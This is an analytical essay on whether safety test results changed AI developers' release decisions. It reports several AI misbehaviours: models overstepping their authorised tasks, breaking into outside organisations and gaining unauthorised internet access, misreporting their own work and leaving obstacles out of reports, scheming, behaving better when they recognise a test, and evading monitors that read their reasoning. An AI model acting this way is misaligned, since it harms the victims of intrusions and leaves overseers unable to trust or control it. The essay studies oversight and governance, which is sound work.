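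OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, even when it gave no outward sign.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

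On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when doing so could create safety risks.

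The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and unauthorised behaviour, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

These tests mostly measured the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and OpenAI did not tie the decision to a published threshold. The framework may still have supported the decision. For models with Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI counts unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of two routes to severe harm that its safeguards must cover. But no public rule specifies how often a model may exceed its instructions before OpenAI has to hold it back, so the company seems to have used its own judgement.

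The timing makes it hard to know how much the test results mattered. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after an incident described below. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under new pressure over how people could abuse their models. In a quieter month, OpenAI might have responded to the same results by launching the model with a few extra warnings.

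News reports also disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the effect on users may have been a wait of several weeks.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei disclosed several delays at Anthropic, which some news reports treated as one. The delay most clearly based on a test result concerned the company's filters against misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

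It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy required the release pause. The policy commits the company to keep its safeguards against biological weapons at least as strong as those of May 2025. If the filters would have let through more biological misuse than before, releasing the models could have broken that commitment. If the problem was another kind of misuse, or if Anthropic wanted better filters for better models, the pause was voluntary. The pause did not stop all launches. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its strongest ones.

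Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident, or credible worry about one, caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

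These measures fit what Anthropic declared earlier that month about its research threshold. The 14-day wait is meant as a first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself. But Amodei presented the measures as proactive, and Anthropic's policy did not require them. Nobody can test the next model before training it, so the training delay could have responded only to results from earlier models and forecasts about the next one.

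### Pauses after real incidents

Developers halted training altogether mainly after something had gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

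OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the two-week pause. On 18 August, it linked the slower pace to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it said it had paused after the incident to harden the systems used in training. The incident was probably the main cause, since it exposed weaknesses in those systems, but the Astra results may have prolonged the wait for the largest run.

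A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of an OpenAI post, reports that a model in training used a network configuration flaw to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI believes the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

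An incident gives a developer information that a test usually can't. The Hugging Face breach proved that the agents would attack a real company and that OpenAI's security would fail to stop them. The victim also detected the intrusion independently, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. A bad test score usually stays private until the company publishes it. Investors, regulators and journalists can therefore put more pressure on a developer after an incident than after a test that reveals an equally serious risk.

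Test results and incidents overlap, because several incidents happened during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists breaches during cybersecurity tests of models from Google and Meta. When Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, they discovered that the company's models had hacked three organisations. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, but it was no use until staff looked at it. Testing for hacking ability can cause the harm it is meant to prevent if the test environment isn't secure.

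### Models that developers released anyway

GPT-6.2 Astra is the closest recent example of a release despite worrying results. OpenAI's documentation, which thezvi quotes, rates it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

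OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work, so the last finding raises the possibility that OpenAI lowered its standard for the new model. Outsiders can't check this, because the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and not with the shelved model. The new model may have been much more honest than the shelved one. Most of its alignment scores were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

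OpenAI's framework allowed the release because the company judged its own safeguards sufficient. thezvi doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the situations that matter most.

Developers have also launched models without publishing results from dangerous-capability tests at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its safety results until August. A developer may still have run tests, but without a report, outsiders can't tell whether it ignored a bad result.

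Outside testers have had mixed success in changing developers' decisions. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed so readily. Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. METR's view that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the research threshold had less visible effect, since Anthropic did not declare the threshold met until November. METR may have contributed to the November delays, though Amodei did not attribute them to it.

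### How often a policy required the response

| Model | Worrying result | What the developer did | Whether its policy required this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help novices make biological weapons | Released it with stronger safeguards | Probably, though Anthropic called it proactive |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possibly High in biology | Released it with the safeguards for High | Yes, once OpenAI chose the label |
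| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Limited it to cyber-defence partners | Apparently not |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Delayed some work, added safeguards, restricted cyber features | Yes, but OpenAI judged what was sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deceptive reports and unauthorised actions | Shelved it | No published trigger |
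| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Misuse filters below standard | Paused general release | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical in hacking, High in self-improvement | Released it with more safeguards | Safeguards yes, holding back no |

No published threshold clearly required the longest restriction (Mythos) or the only decision to shelve a model (GPT-6.1 Astra). When a threshold did apply, the developer usually released the model with more safeguards. Thresholds can still be useful, because a good safeguard can protect people with fewer drawbacks than withholding the product. These cases also don't show that discretion works better than rules, since a company under less public pressure might have used the same discretion to launch.

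### What would have happened without the test

None of these cases has a control group, so nobody knows what the developer would have decided about the same model without the result. Suppose tests flag ten models and the developer adds safeguards to all ten. If it would have added safeguards to eight anyway, because it already expected them to be dangerous, the tests changed only two decisions. In the kidney action team's trial, doctors likewise took some of the recommended actions without seeing the recommendations.

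A few comparisons within companies help a little in judging whether test results changed what developers did. One is between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and another comes from OpenAI's monitoring rules after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI required new monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The incident alone can't easily explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than Sol, and the rule changed on the day OpenAI announced the result. The monitoring was also a substantial commitment, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. This is probably the best evidence that a test result changed what a developer did, although OpenAI might have watched its most powerful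 new model more closely anyway.

The public record is also selective. Amodei listed nine costly safety decisions while his record as chief executive was under attack. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its model had hacked three companies in May. Suppose developers get 20 worrying results, change their plans after 8 and go ahead unchanged after 12. If they publicise all 8 changes but only 2 of the other cases, outsiders see a response in 8 out of 10 cases, or 80%, when the true rate is 40%. Some unflattering cases do become public, such as the findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders don't know what share stays private.

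Even when a test clearly changed a decision, the change may not have prevented any harm. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, which is more relevant to whether harm was prevented than a count of delayed launches. But some of the people blocked would have failed anyway, and others may have turned to a different model. The harms that worry developers most are also so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

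### Records that could settle it

The most useful record would be a plan, dated before the test, in which the people in charge write down when they intend to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards, and what result they expect. An outsider could then compare the plan with what happened. The test did not cause the restriction on cyber features if the plan already included it, but probably did if the plan scheduled a general launch for the following week.

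Developers would have to keep these records for clean results too, because launches also run late for ordinary reasons. If launches are three weeks late on average after clean results and five weeks late after worrying ones, the worrying results explain at most about two weeks of the delay. Someone who looked only at the worrying results would attribute all five weeks to them. The records should also include model versions that the developer abandoned early, since a bad result may lead staff to retrain a model long before it has a launch date.

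A developer could run a small experiment in which it randomly divides its senior safety staff into two panels for each new model. Both panels would get the same information, except that only one would see the dangerous-capability results. Each would recommend whether and how to release the model, and the company would act on the informed panel's advice. Over a dozen models, the differences between the panels' recommendations would indicate how much the results mattered. Rumours about a bad result could reach the other panel, which would make the tests look less influential than they are.

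Outsiders now have somewhat better access to such records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will see OpenAI's training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions, and that assessors may also see internal documents and talk to staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, includes protocols for resolving disputes and publishing findings. But the first projects concern models' alignment and how well the monitoring works, and none is designed to find out why OpenAI released or withheld a model.

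A court case might reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand launch schedules, test reports and messages in which staff argued about them. Those documents would cover one company and were not written for research, but they could show what OpenAI had planned before it saw the results.
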